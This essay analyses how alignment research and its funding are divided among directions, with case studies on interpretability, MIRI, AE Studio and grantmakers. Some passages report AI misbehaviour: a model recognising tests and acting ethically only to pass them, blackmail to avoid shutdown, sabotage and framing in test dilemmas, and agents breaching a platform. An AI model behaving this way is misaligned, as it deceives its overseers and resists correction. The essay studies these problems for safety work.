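The bomb scientists knew from theory what success required. By 1940 the main facts about fission were public, and physicists could name several ways to reach a chain reaction. Alignment researchers do not agree on what would be sufficient, so a list of five directions may not include any that would work. This is a reason to explore more directions than the wartime leaders did, but also to spend some of the money on finding out what a solution would have to do.

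Alignment researchers also have no agreed test of whether a method works. A model may behave well because the method worked or because it recognised the test. Even accurate results can mislead if they don't carry over to new conditions. At Los Alamos, the measurements of cyclotron plutonium were accurate, but the plutonium later produced in reactors behaved differently. Alignment researchers similarly test their methods on today's models and hope the results will hold for stronger ones. Los Alamos learned of its problem 15 months before the first test explosion, when work on a backup was already under way. An alignment team might learn of such a problem only after a company has deployed the stronger model.

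If the first approach to alignment fails, there may be no chance to try another. The Manhattan Project could test implosion in an empty desert, and vaccine developers could test candidates on volunteers under medical supervision, so both could try again after a failed test. But if a misaligned AI is already building its successors, as Lifland and colleagues fear, a backup that needs another year of work is useless. Alignment funders therefore have more reason than General Groves had on the Manhattan Project to finish a backup before anyone needs it.

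The deadline for alignment research is also less certain. Warp Speed's officials could reject any vaccine that would not be in large trials by November because they had set the date themselves, and a vaccine that arrived a few months late would still have saved many lives. The bomb project is a closer match, since its leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first but did not know when. The bomb came too late to use against Germany, which surrendered two months before the first test. An alignment funder cannot use a single cut-off, as Warp Speed did, but can group research directions by whether they would be ready in one, three or six years and fund some in each group.

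No central body controls alignment research. A company can run parallel teams in its own laboratory, and a funder can move its own grants, but neither can switch the whole field to a backup approach in two weeks, the way Oppenheimer switched Los Alamos.

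## How alignment research is spread and what earlier bets returned

Many researchers, companies and funders decide separately which alignment research to do or fund. For the most complete count of this work, dated July 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. Based on titles and abstracts, the model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as work on AI safety, a category that includes alignment.

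Safety's share of accepted conference papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 NeurIPS had not yet taken place. Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that the researchers could check. The method misses some links, but specialised funders probably pay for only a small part of the safety research these conferences now publish.

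The language model also sorted the safety papers into 17 areas:

| Area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training: training models to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness: resisting inputs designed to fool a model | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming: attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
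| Safeguards: filters and other protections around a model | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other areas | 267 | 11% |

Seventeen areas sounds broad, but nearly half the papers are in the first two. The effective number of areas allows for this. It is

1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₁₇²),

where each *p* is one area's share of the papers. The sum in brackets is the chance that two papers picked at random belong to the same area. Here that chance is 0.164, so the effective number is about 6.1. The papers are as concentrated as they would be if researchers had divided them equally among six areas. Equal shares of all 17 would give 17, and a field with only one area would give 1.

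The small areas have still grown because the whole field has grown. Their 267 papers outnumber the 215 that the conferences accepted on all of AI safety from 2019 to 2023. Several of these areas, such as monitoring and research on scheming, started from almost nothing.

### How much depends on the labels

The effective number depends heavily on how the areas are divided. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards all deal with attacks on models or defences against them. If they were counted as one area, it would have 783 papers, more than interpretability, and the effective number would fall to 4.2.

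Finer labels raise the effective number. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a page of Arb Research's 2025 review, divides interpretability into 14 agendas with 202 papers between them. If the 657 conference papers were spread over those agendas in the same proportions, the effective number for the whole field would be 10.7. A figure of six is therefore useful for comparing years under the same labels, but not for deciding whether the field is broad enough.

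The labels were also not designed to show which projects would fail together. Alignment training, red-teaming and evaluations of dangerous capabilities count as three areas, with 798 papers between them. But researchers in all three judge a model largely by its behaviour in tests, so a model that detected the tests could produce misleading results in all three at once. Counting independent directions would require regrouping the papers by the assumptions they rely on, as Dung and Mai did by hand for seven techniques.

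Conference papers are also only part of the field's work, much of which appears in preprints, blog posts and company reports. The count includes only nine papers on control, but Arb Research lists Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as working on it. The language model classified papers from their titles and abstracts alone, and had to separate safety from neighbouring subjects such as fairness and factual accuracy. Its count includes some papers that have little to do with the dangers of transformative AI.

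Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, mostly on the teams that finish companies' models. By headcount, it may be the field's largest bet, although interpretability has the most papers.

Papers also reflect decisions that researchers made a year or more earlier. For a more current signal, Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the projects and mentor streams that four training programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) had listed publicly, and labelled them by theme. Garg treats each project as a bet by the people training the next researchers. If the projects cluster in a few areas, the next research leaders probably will too. But fellowships favour work that a newcomer can do in a few months, so this method could easily miss a five-year theoretical research programme.

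### Interpretability as a large, deep bet

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. Its early aims were very ambitious. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the research of the time as a foundation and superposition as the first problem to solve. Superposition means a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to many unrelated things and researchers learn little from studying it. Olah hoped that solving this problem would let researchers scale up the work.

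The most popular tool for the problem was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hoped that each feature would match one concept people could recognise. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later published a frank account of that work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

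The team had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the model's activity using a limited number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how to interpret them. A perfect score would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and the team could not say how much error was acceptable. In the six months after the paper that popularized the method, they learned little about whether it could do what they wanted, which in the bandit models is like repeatedly pulling an arm without seeing its payouts.

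The team had predicted that a classifier built on sparse autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but in practical tests it mostly did not. Attempts to use the features for unlearning also went poorly. The features did help researchers discover things they had not known to look for, such as a goal deliberately hidden in a model. The team decided that sparse autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough to justify the field's investment in them, and moved on to other work.

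Nanda and colleagues cite a much simpler piece of research as a better example to follow. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived it from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken a lot of work to develop, did no better.

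The DeepMind team now starts from a "proxy task", a measurable problem on current models whose solution would show real progress towards a larger goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first and limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks. If they cannot find a task that would test what they have learned, they move on. Short timelines are one reason for the change, since the team particularly values work that would bring benefits within two to five years. But its members think tight feedback would be worth having even if AGI were 20 years away.

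They would keep reverse engineering as "one bet among several", but argue that an additional researcher would probably achieve more on practical problems. According to Wiblin, Nanda is more pessimistic about the original goal and thinks its most ambitious version is probably dead.

The published literature had barely begun to reflect this shift in 2025. Arb Research's list for that year has 44 papers on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, and only three on pragmatic interpretability. Part of the gap is due to labels, because the list puts 15 papers on steering models and 11 on detecting lies in separate categories. Arb Research also estimates that 30 to 60 people work on pragmatic interpretability, a large number for an area with only three listed papers.

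### Whether interpretability took too many people

In May 2026 Dan Braun, who works on reverse engineering, started an argument about ambition in *Dan Braun's Shortform* by thanking people whose risky research had not succeeded. Braun wished the median safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, and thought jobs and funding pushed people toward less ambitious ones.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall because its researchers could have done more useful work instead. He thought its air of ambition had also made the research worse. He wished people had taken the pragmatic attitude earlier, or had been much more careful when claiming progress towards the ambitious goals.

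Such doubts had already appeared in December 2023, when *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate that included Shlegeris and Nanda, opened with a sceptic's statement that existing work was far from useful and failed to explain much of what models could do. The sceptic also conceded that nobody could be very confident that such a new field would fail.

Interpretability research could have been well worth starting even if too many people went into it. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, if two equally promising directions had 200 and 20 researchers, the next person would add ten times as much to the smaller one. A gap of this kind would be enough to support Shlegeris's criticism.

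But the criticism also depends on what the researchers would otherwise have done. Some might have joined a neglected direction such as control, while others might have gone into ordinary AI development because interpretability was what attracted them to safety. Nobody has measured how many were in each group, so any estimate of the opportunity cost is a guess.

Braun regards some of the boom's output, such as applying sparse autoencoders to a new problem or improving them slightly, as incremental work. His list of ambitious research includes some interpretability, the theory of deep learning, agent foundations and Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI. He and Shlegeris mainly disagree about how far the expected value of ambitious research exceeds that of incremental research. Shlegeris was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical programme, but could not think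 of an ambitious direction that he wanted the community to encourage more strongly.

Richard Ngo, another participant, thought trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people ignore interesting directions they do not yet know how to scale. He would rather encourage creative or beautiful work. Someone else observed that people with ambitious programmes tend to have less research experience, even though ambitious research is harder to do well. A narrow project with quick feedback may be a better start for a newcomer.

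The participants largely agreed that jobs discourage ambitious research. Braun guessed that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety research at an AI company. The participants disagreed about whether funding also discourages ambitious research, and one grantmaker pointed to about $40 million in a year for ambitious mathematical work.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues against the pragmatic turn. It says that interpretability requires the extra work of opening up a model, but critics then compare it with easier methods that treat the model as a black box. Only the work that wins this comparison survives, whether or not it produced understanding. DeepMind's team would answer that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to find a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. But proxy tasks only cover kinds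 of understanding that researchers already know how to test.

Interpretability would have been a better bet with an earlier practical check, even with equally ambitious goals. A funder could have paid for the same autoencoder research and asked, after six months, for one prediction that should hold if the method worked. A failed prediction would have given people evidence to use in deciding whether to join, though it would not have proved the original goal impossible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now take complementary approaches to interpretability, so the field has not had to choose between them.

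### AE Studio's search for neglected ideas

AE Studio, a company that funds its research from other business, has explicitly chosen breadth as its strategy. It looks for plausible alignment ideas that hardly anyone is working on. It published a list of about ten and offered small prizes for more, including to people who had no time to pursue their own suggestions.

The company's ideas included building brain–computer interfaces to make people more capable and training AI on signals from human brains, which might convey what people want better than their ratings do. It also pursued "self-other overlap", which trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope of reducing deception. It preferred methods that assume little about how future AI will be built, because a method that fits only one design could become useless when the design changes.

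Critics warned that some research directions could do harm, whereas most models of parallel research assume that a failed direction only wastes its budget. An AI that learns from brain signals might learn to manipulate them, and better brain–computer interfaces would also help people with bad intentions. One critic therefore wanted to judge each idea by its potential harm as well as its promise. AE Studio accepted that such risks were serious, and one of its researchers granted that some approaches are neglected for good reason.

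*The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, Arb Research's 2025 entry on the strategy, estimates that about 15 people work on it full time and lists three papers. One is about self-other overlap, one applies ideas from mechanics to language models, and one examines when models report having subjective experiences. The aim is to find methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make a model both safer and more capable. AI companies would have a commercial reason to adopt such methods.

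Fifteen people could not have pursued ten ideas seriously at once. Dividing them among three ideas gives five people per idea, which is about the smallest size at which research groups seem to work well. The strategy considers many ideas but can develop only a few at a time.

Three papers are weak evidence of whether the strategy works, because anyone who backs neglected ideas should expect most of them to fail. A funder might think it equally likely that 5% of such ideas are valuable and that none are. If all three of AE Studio's ideas failed, the funder should still give the 5% view a 46% chance, and it would take 40 failures to lower that to 11%. A small team will not test 40 ideas in three years, so a funder planning over that period would have to decide whether to back this kind of search without learning much about its success rate.

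### MIRI's withdrawal from its theoretical programme

MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found in 2000, bet on depth by pursuing research that needs a lot of serial time. Its best-known programme was agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason about itself, about other agents, and about facts it has not had time to work out. The programme had little academic competition. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe concern until quite recently.

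In 2017 MIRI began a second research programme, which it kept mostly private. In December 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed, meaning that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it the main effort. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the race to build more powerful AI. Its agent foundations team left later that year.

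MIRI's 2020 announcement was a judgment about a particular line of research, but its 2024 decision was mainly about time. MIRI could have made the 2024 decision even if the theory was sound and needed only another 20 years. The decision follows naturally from Soares's toy model. The Manhattan Project had dropped the centrifuge for a similar reason, although the idea was sound.

Agent foundations has produced some respected mathematics, including a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, but it has not given companies a technique for aligning their models. In the discussion that Braun started, one participant appreciated that people had tried agent foundations but did not want to encourage more to take it up. The conference count includes 27 papers on agent foundations, about 1% of the total.

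MIRI's private programme probably helped the rest of the field less. A failed direction is useful partly because others can avoid repeating it, or notice when the reason it failed no longer applies. Outsiders know that MIRI lost hope in the programme, but they do not know in much detail what it tried.

### When test scores improve but the model does not

Carefully measured, published results can also be misleading. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that it is about to be shut down and has a chance to blackmail an engineer to prevent it. Others tempt the model to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

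The obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas where the assistant resists the temptation. An alternative was to train it on conversations where a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in the original test after each kind of training.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
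| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods do equally well on this test, though the advice needs far less data. Anthropic also ran separate automated audits for many other kinds of misbehaviour. In those audits, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train directly on cases like the test, because doing so removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

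Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's public models, had the same problem. Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Sonnet 4.5 also scored a perfect 0% on Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them.

If these methods had been rival projects in a programme of staged funding, the original test could easily have led the funder to back the wrong one. The team working on similar dilemmas could have reported that misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%, then 3% and finally 1%. The advice team's results depended on a step in which a model rewrites each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. A funder who reviewed the advice project before the step was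 added would probably have dropped the better method.

Anthropic could tell the methods apart because it had audits that resembled neither set of training data. A funder could also hold back some tests from the teams it supports and use them only to decide which teams to keep funding. Once researchers start choosing methods by their scores on these tests, the tests become another target to optimise, so somebody has to keep producing new ones. Funding independent tests may therefore add more to a portfolio than funding another research direction, especially when many of its directions rely on the same test.

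Even a fresh audit measures only current models. The result for advice is more convincing than the result for similar dilemmas because it carried over to situations unlike those in training. The experiment could not show whether it would also carry over to a model much more capable than Sonnet 4.

Judging people involves the same difficulty. The MATS fellowship worked hard to teach research taste, the ability to recognise which problems and approaches are promising. One participant in the discussion about ambition thought this had failed because nobody had a good way to check whether anyone's taste was improving. A funder who backs trusted researchers instead of particular projects avoids relying on a misleading test, but still has to decide whom to trust.

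Breadth is more vulnerable to misleading feedback when a funder starts eight directions in order to pick one, because the choice depends on the tests used to compare them. It is less vulnerable when a company can use several methods together, for example by training a model well and also monitoring it as though the training had failed. The company then doesn't need to know which method is better, as long as the methods don't fail for the same reason.

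## How funders divide the money

In 2017 donors gave about $9 million to AI safety work. Coefficient Giving, now the field's largest funder, gave more than $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover policy work and training programmes as well as alignment research. They come from *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient.

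Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, tried both a broad programme of research grants and a very deep one within about fifteen months.

### An open call and a $160 million grant

Open Philanthropy took a broad approach in early 2025 with an open call for technical research in 21 areas (*Request for Proposals*, 2025). It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on grants of $50,000 to $5 million. An even split would have given each area about $1.9 million, barely enough to run one small research group for three years.

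Open Philanthropy marked eight research areas as favourites, and half of them involved attacking models or testing defences against attack. It set a higher bar for funding three others, including entirely new ways to align superintelligence, although it thought the existing approaches might all prove insufficient. The call therefore covered many established directions but was cautious about new ones. Open Philanthropy described the list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with".

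The deep programme is a grant of $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that had existed for about a month when it announced the money in July 2026. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" in Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant is four times the planned budget of the 2025 call. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million as unconditional and $52 million as conditional.

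Other grants have grown too. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that the funder has ever made came in 2026. It now encourages grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries, and it wants to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction. It does not think every organisation should grow.

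A funder can make one very large grant and still have a broad portfolio. If Coefficient spends $1 billion this year, Resolution's grant is at most 16% of that, and the rest could pay for 420 grants of $2 million each, though somebody would have to find and judge that many projects.

### Why Resolution wants to be large

Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, leads Resolution. Its founders come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group whose alignment research applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn.

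Tests on today's models can't give Resolution as much confidence as it wants that an approach to building superintelligence will be safe, so it is betting on more rigorous theory. Theory is usually slow, and Soares thought some of it would take decades. Resolution is trying to speed it up by combining theorists with experimenters and engineers, and by automating part of the research with AI. It expects to need more computing power, people or both later.

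Automation also has a high start-up cost. If a group needed, say, $10 million of software and computing before its automated tools produced anything useful, sixteen groups with $10 million each would have nothing left for research.

A large organisation can give scarce research leaders plenty of staff, and a large, secure grant helps a nonprofit compete with AI companies for researchers. But Kidd's warning about organisations that outgrow their management also applies, since a nonprofit founded in June has had little time to learn how much research it can manage.

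Resolution is one organisation that pursues more than one research direction. If singular learning theory disappoints, its leaders can move people to something else without waiting for a new grant, as Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos. Its directions could still fail together, for example if no useful theory is ready in time, or if automated research produces proofs of the wrong things. Funding five theory groups under separate management would not remove those risks, so a funder would also need some projects that depend on neither theory nor automation.

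### Funders who back many groups

Before some of its members left for Resolution, the AI Security Institute's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund for research around the world. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives breadth as a reason, arguing that no single organisation can make AGI safe and that independent researchers can pursue ideas outside the leading laboratories. Some of the people who judged proposals for the fund now work at Resolution, the field's most concentrated bet.

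Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for founders to start ambitious safety projects on problems "that no one owns". This should add more breadth than a general call for proposals, because the funder picks a gap first and then looks for someone to fill it. It also directly addresses the shortage of leaders.

Much smaller grants can support more people but restrict their work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. Suggested topics range from filtering dangerous training data to predicting when models will exploit flaws in their rewards, and the company deliberately left the list open. A hundred full-sized grants would cost $5 million at list price. They would cover many questions, but all the projects would use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.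 Credits do not pay salaries, so the grants mostly suit researchers who already have jobs.

The Corrigibility Research Fund gives small prizes for finished work on corrigibility, which means that an AI accepts correction from people. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) reports a $48,000 round that followed one of $27,000. The two rounds went to about two dozen researchers, or roughly $3,000 each, which is too little to fund the research. The fund supports only this one direction. With prizes, the funder doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed, but researchers whose projects fail get nothing. Harms hopes to make the prizes large and regular enough for people to plan around, which would take years.

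### Letting more people decide

A funder can also gain breadth by letting more people approve grants. In regranting, a donor gives several individuals their own budgets and lets each choose projects. Manifund, for example, does this. It also runs *Trace*, a database of grants from public sources, which could help regrantors see what others have already funded.

The Lightcone Commons platform uses a similar idea. Evaluators recommend projects, including ones that have not applied, and donors decide whose recommendations to follow. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving in that round. If one donor is giving $9 million and another $3 million, and both want to fund a $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. Donors don't have to commit money before seeing the applications. Earlier systems that the platform's developers helped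 build have distributed more than $100 million.

The rule for splitting costs addresses the problem of donors waiting for each other to pay, which affects new projects most. Each donor would rather go last, because if others pay for the project, the donor can spend the money on something else. An early investor in a company gets more shares for each dollar, but a donor gets no shares and so lacks that reason to go first. While every donor waits, the founder may take another job.

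An unusual proposal has to convince most members of a committee that needs broad agreement, but only one independent evaluator whom a donor trusts. If each of ten evaluators has a 10% chance of recognising an unusual good idea, the chance that at least one does is 65%. But if each has a 5% chance of mistaking a worthless proposal for a good one, the chance that at least one does is 40%. Letting more people decide is therefore safest when grants are small and failed projects do no harm beyond the money spent. These percentages are correct only if evaluators judge independently, and those who know one another and read the same websites will make more similar choices.

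### Too few people to judge proposals

Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years making grants at Coefficient, estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers would raise the figure to 70–90. At Coefficient, he regularly saw the team reject or delay plausible proposals because nobody had time to evaluate them.

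If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $17 million to $33 million, or 17 to 33 grants of $1 million. Hazell spent about a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees and writing strategy memos. A grantmaker who did the same would have four to nine working days to find, investigate and write up each project.

Large grants relieve this pressure because they take less time to investigate per dollar. Suppose a $1 million grant takes 10 days to investigate, a $20 million grant takes 40, and a grantmaker has 150 days a year for investigations. The grantmaker could give out $15 million a year in small grants or $75 million in large ones. If the unspent money would otherwise sit idle, the large grants do more good in total as long as they achieve more than a fifth as much per dollar. Studies of science grants mostly find that returns diminish with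 size, but a funder in this position can accept a substantial drop in returns.

A shortage of grantmakers can push a funder towards depth even if it would prefer breadth. When money is the constraint, a funder should rank projects by the good they do per dollar. When grantmakers' time is the constraint, it should rank them by the good they do per day of investigation, which puts small speculative projects by unknown people near the bottom. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year. If each year brings a one-in-three chance that it becomes too late for the money to help, waiting a year reduces the money's expected value by a third.

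The main obstacle to hiring more grantmakers is trust rather than salaries, since funders set high standards for the people who commit millions on their behalf. Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money that donors allocate through them. On $1 billion, that would be $20 million, enough to pay 80 people $250,000 each, which is more people than Hazell estimates work in the whole profession. Large funders could avoid some of the trust problem by giving money to regranting programmes, which need one investigation and can then make many small grants.

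More grantmakers would help less if there were few good projects to find. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had limited its grantmaking. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. The two shortages are connected, because grantmakers also create projects. Hazell, for example, encouraged a policy institute to start a fellowship it had considered but not pursued.

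### Do short timelines call for uncorrelated bets?

In April 2026 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do good efficiently, argued that short timelines and plentiful money both favour breadth. Its case runs as follows:

1. When money is scarce, the main danger is funding the wrong projects. When money is plentiful, it is failing to fund the right ones because they don't fit the funder's way of judging.
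2. AI safety is too complex and unstable for anyone to calculate which project has the highest expected value. Funders should start many small experiments, watch what happens and enlarge those that work.
3. The experiments should be uncorrelated. For the essay's author this means backing people who disagree about what alignment is and what counts as evidence, as well as people who study different topics.
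4. Funders want reasons they can defend in advance, so they systematically overlook such projects.

The author calls this a direct application of portfolio theory, the branch of finance that explains why investors diversify. Splitting money evenly between two unrelated investments with the same expected return and the same risk halves the variance without changing the expected return. The analogy needs checking, because a funder who needs one adequate solution to alignment has no particular reason to want a low variance.

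The advice about correlation still holds because less correlated directions are more likely to produce at least one success, not because they lower variance. If two directions each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 30% if they always succeed or fail together, 51% if they are independent, and 60% if each works only when the other fails. If the outcome counts as 1 when at least one direction succeeds and 0 otherwise, independence raises its variance from 0.21 to 0.25 compared with full correlation.

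Portfolio theory is a worse guide to risk. Suppose a solution must score at least 80 to be adequate. Ten cautious projects are each certain to score 5, and ten independent long shots each have a 5% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise score 0. Both kinds of project average 5, so an investor who dislikes variance would choose the cautious ones. But no cautious project would be adequate, while the long shots have about a 40% chance of producing at least one adequate solution.

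Venture capital is a closer analogy, and one AI safety fund makes the comparison in *Our grantmaking process*. The fund accepts many failures in the hope of a few very large successes. But alignment funders have no signal as clear as the sales that venture capitalists can check before investing more in a company.

Funders also cannot spread money as thinly as an investor who puts $100 into each of a thousand companies, because each research direction needs a working team. An uncorrelated direction still needs a high enough chance of success to be a better use of money and staff than an existing one.

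Rigid requirements can exclude good projects, as the essay says, but its own example suggests that funders can often judge unusual work fairly soon. In a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a model's behaviour. The researchers measured the resulting model's capability and bias, and found it as capable as a model that followed principles written by Anthropic's experts, and less biased. They did not show that public deliberation prevents deception by a much stronger model, and a funder would find that sort of claim hard to judge before or after the grant. 80,000 Hours warns that other funders may have declined to fund a proposal for good reasons.

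Short timelines strengthen the case for starting unrelated directions at the same time, since there may be no second attempt, but weaken the case for small experiments that lead to larger ones. The essay suggests reviewing projects after 6 to 12 months, which allows three to six reviews in three years but only one to three in eighteen months. A funder with plenty of money and little time should therefore back several directions that rest on different assumptions, and give each enough to produce a useful result without a later round. This is broader than funding Resolution alone, but much narrower than funding every worldview the essay refers to.

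### Gates, dates and the decision to stop

Staged funding gives a funder more control than a single yes or no. In Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, which the funder expected to answer within two weeks. Promising applicants then sent a full proposal with a budget and timeline, and the funder aimed to decide about two months later. This process lets a funder consider many ideas with little effort, but the funder is comparing descriptions of research, not results.

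Later funding decisions can take a team's results into account. A grantmaker may promise more money if a team reaches agreed milestones, or make the second half of a grant depend on them. Otherwise, the team has to apply for renewal when the grant ends. A team that meets its milestones can expect the next payment by default, while a team awaiting renewal gets no more money until the funder approves a new grant.

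In most institutions, the grantmaker who knows the project recommends a decision and a senior colleague or donor approves it. On Lightcone Commons, each donor decides whether to fund a project in the next round. If none of them does, the project loses its funding without anyone having to order it to stop. An unpopular project can therefore continue as long as one donor believes in it, but the donors cannot move a whole team to a backup plan, as the leaders of the Manhattan Project could.

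Resolution's grant guarantees $108 million in the first stage and makes another $52 million conditional. Withholding the second stage would therefore save Coefficient about a third of the total. If the second stage has an even chance of going ahead, the expected cost is $134 million. Reversing the amounts would lower that to $106 million, but a new organisation might find it harder to hire with only $52 million guaranteed. Sequential halving compares candidates with each other, whereas Coefficient has to decide whether Resolution is doing well enough without a rival of similar size for comparison.

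Renewal can waste much of a short grant. Suppose a team has one year of funding and its funder takes three months to consider a renewal. The team has to apply in month nine, so the funder can judge only nine months of results, and staff start looking for other jobs at about the same time. If the decision takes six months, which Lightcone Commons claims is typical for charitable grants, the team has to apply halfway through. Short grants with frequent reviews only make sense if the funder can decide quickly. Coefficient has shortened its investigations, which makes staged funding more practical.

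Stopping is also hard for the people involved. Researchers may lose their jobs, and one grantmaker described having to turn down a renewal for a grantee who had not understood earlier criticism. Agreeing on a test and a date at the start would make such decisions less surprising. The test should not discourage ambitious projects by being too easy to pass with safe work, as the profit threshold did in the lemonade-stand experiment.

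Starting small has worked well when there was enough time. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became the MATS fellowship. MATS began with five fellows and now trains several cohorts a year of about a hundred each. That growth took much longer than three years, so a funder who expects AI to automate research in 2027 cannot count on repeating it.

### Money that depends on AI companies

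Much of the money that might fund a broader range of alignment research comes from the companies whose technology that research is meant to make safe. According to 80,000 Hours, Nan Ransohoff estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies are public. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy if both companies go public. If 2% of that went to AI safety, it would add $800 million a year, almost as much as Coefficient plans to spend in 2026.

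Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Listing makes it easier for shareholders to turn their wealth into donations, but the amount still depends on the share price. Stan argues that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI increasingly rises and falls with AI valuations. Redwood Research, for example, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought it in to help investigate how OpenAI's own agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Donors with most of their wealth in one company may also hesitate to fund work that could lower its value.

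Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on a draft said Claude estimated 10%, but that they would have guessed higher. Chen also asks how exposed safety funders are. He considers the exposure of AI companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation obvious, and suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors, also have a lot invested in AI.

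Another commenter wondered whether a crash would matter, since safety funding might be worth much less if AI had stalled. Suppose each doubling of the money adds the same chance of success, as Cotton-Barratt assumed for work. If a crash left funders with a fifth of their money, each remaining dollar would do five times as much good as before, other things being equal. Selling some AI shares now at a fair price would then be worthwhile unless the crash made safety work less than a fifth as useful. A fall that large seems unlikely if the industry stalls, because timelines would probably be longer, which is when Forethought believed funding had the most leverage. But a crash with another cause might not give researchers more time. Chen mentions the possibility of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival's model.

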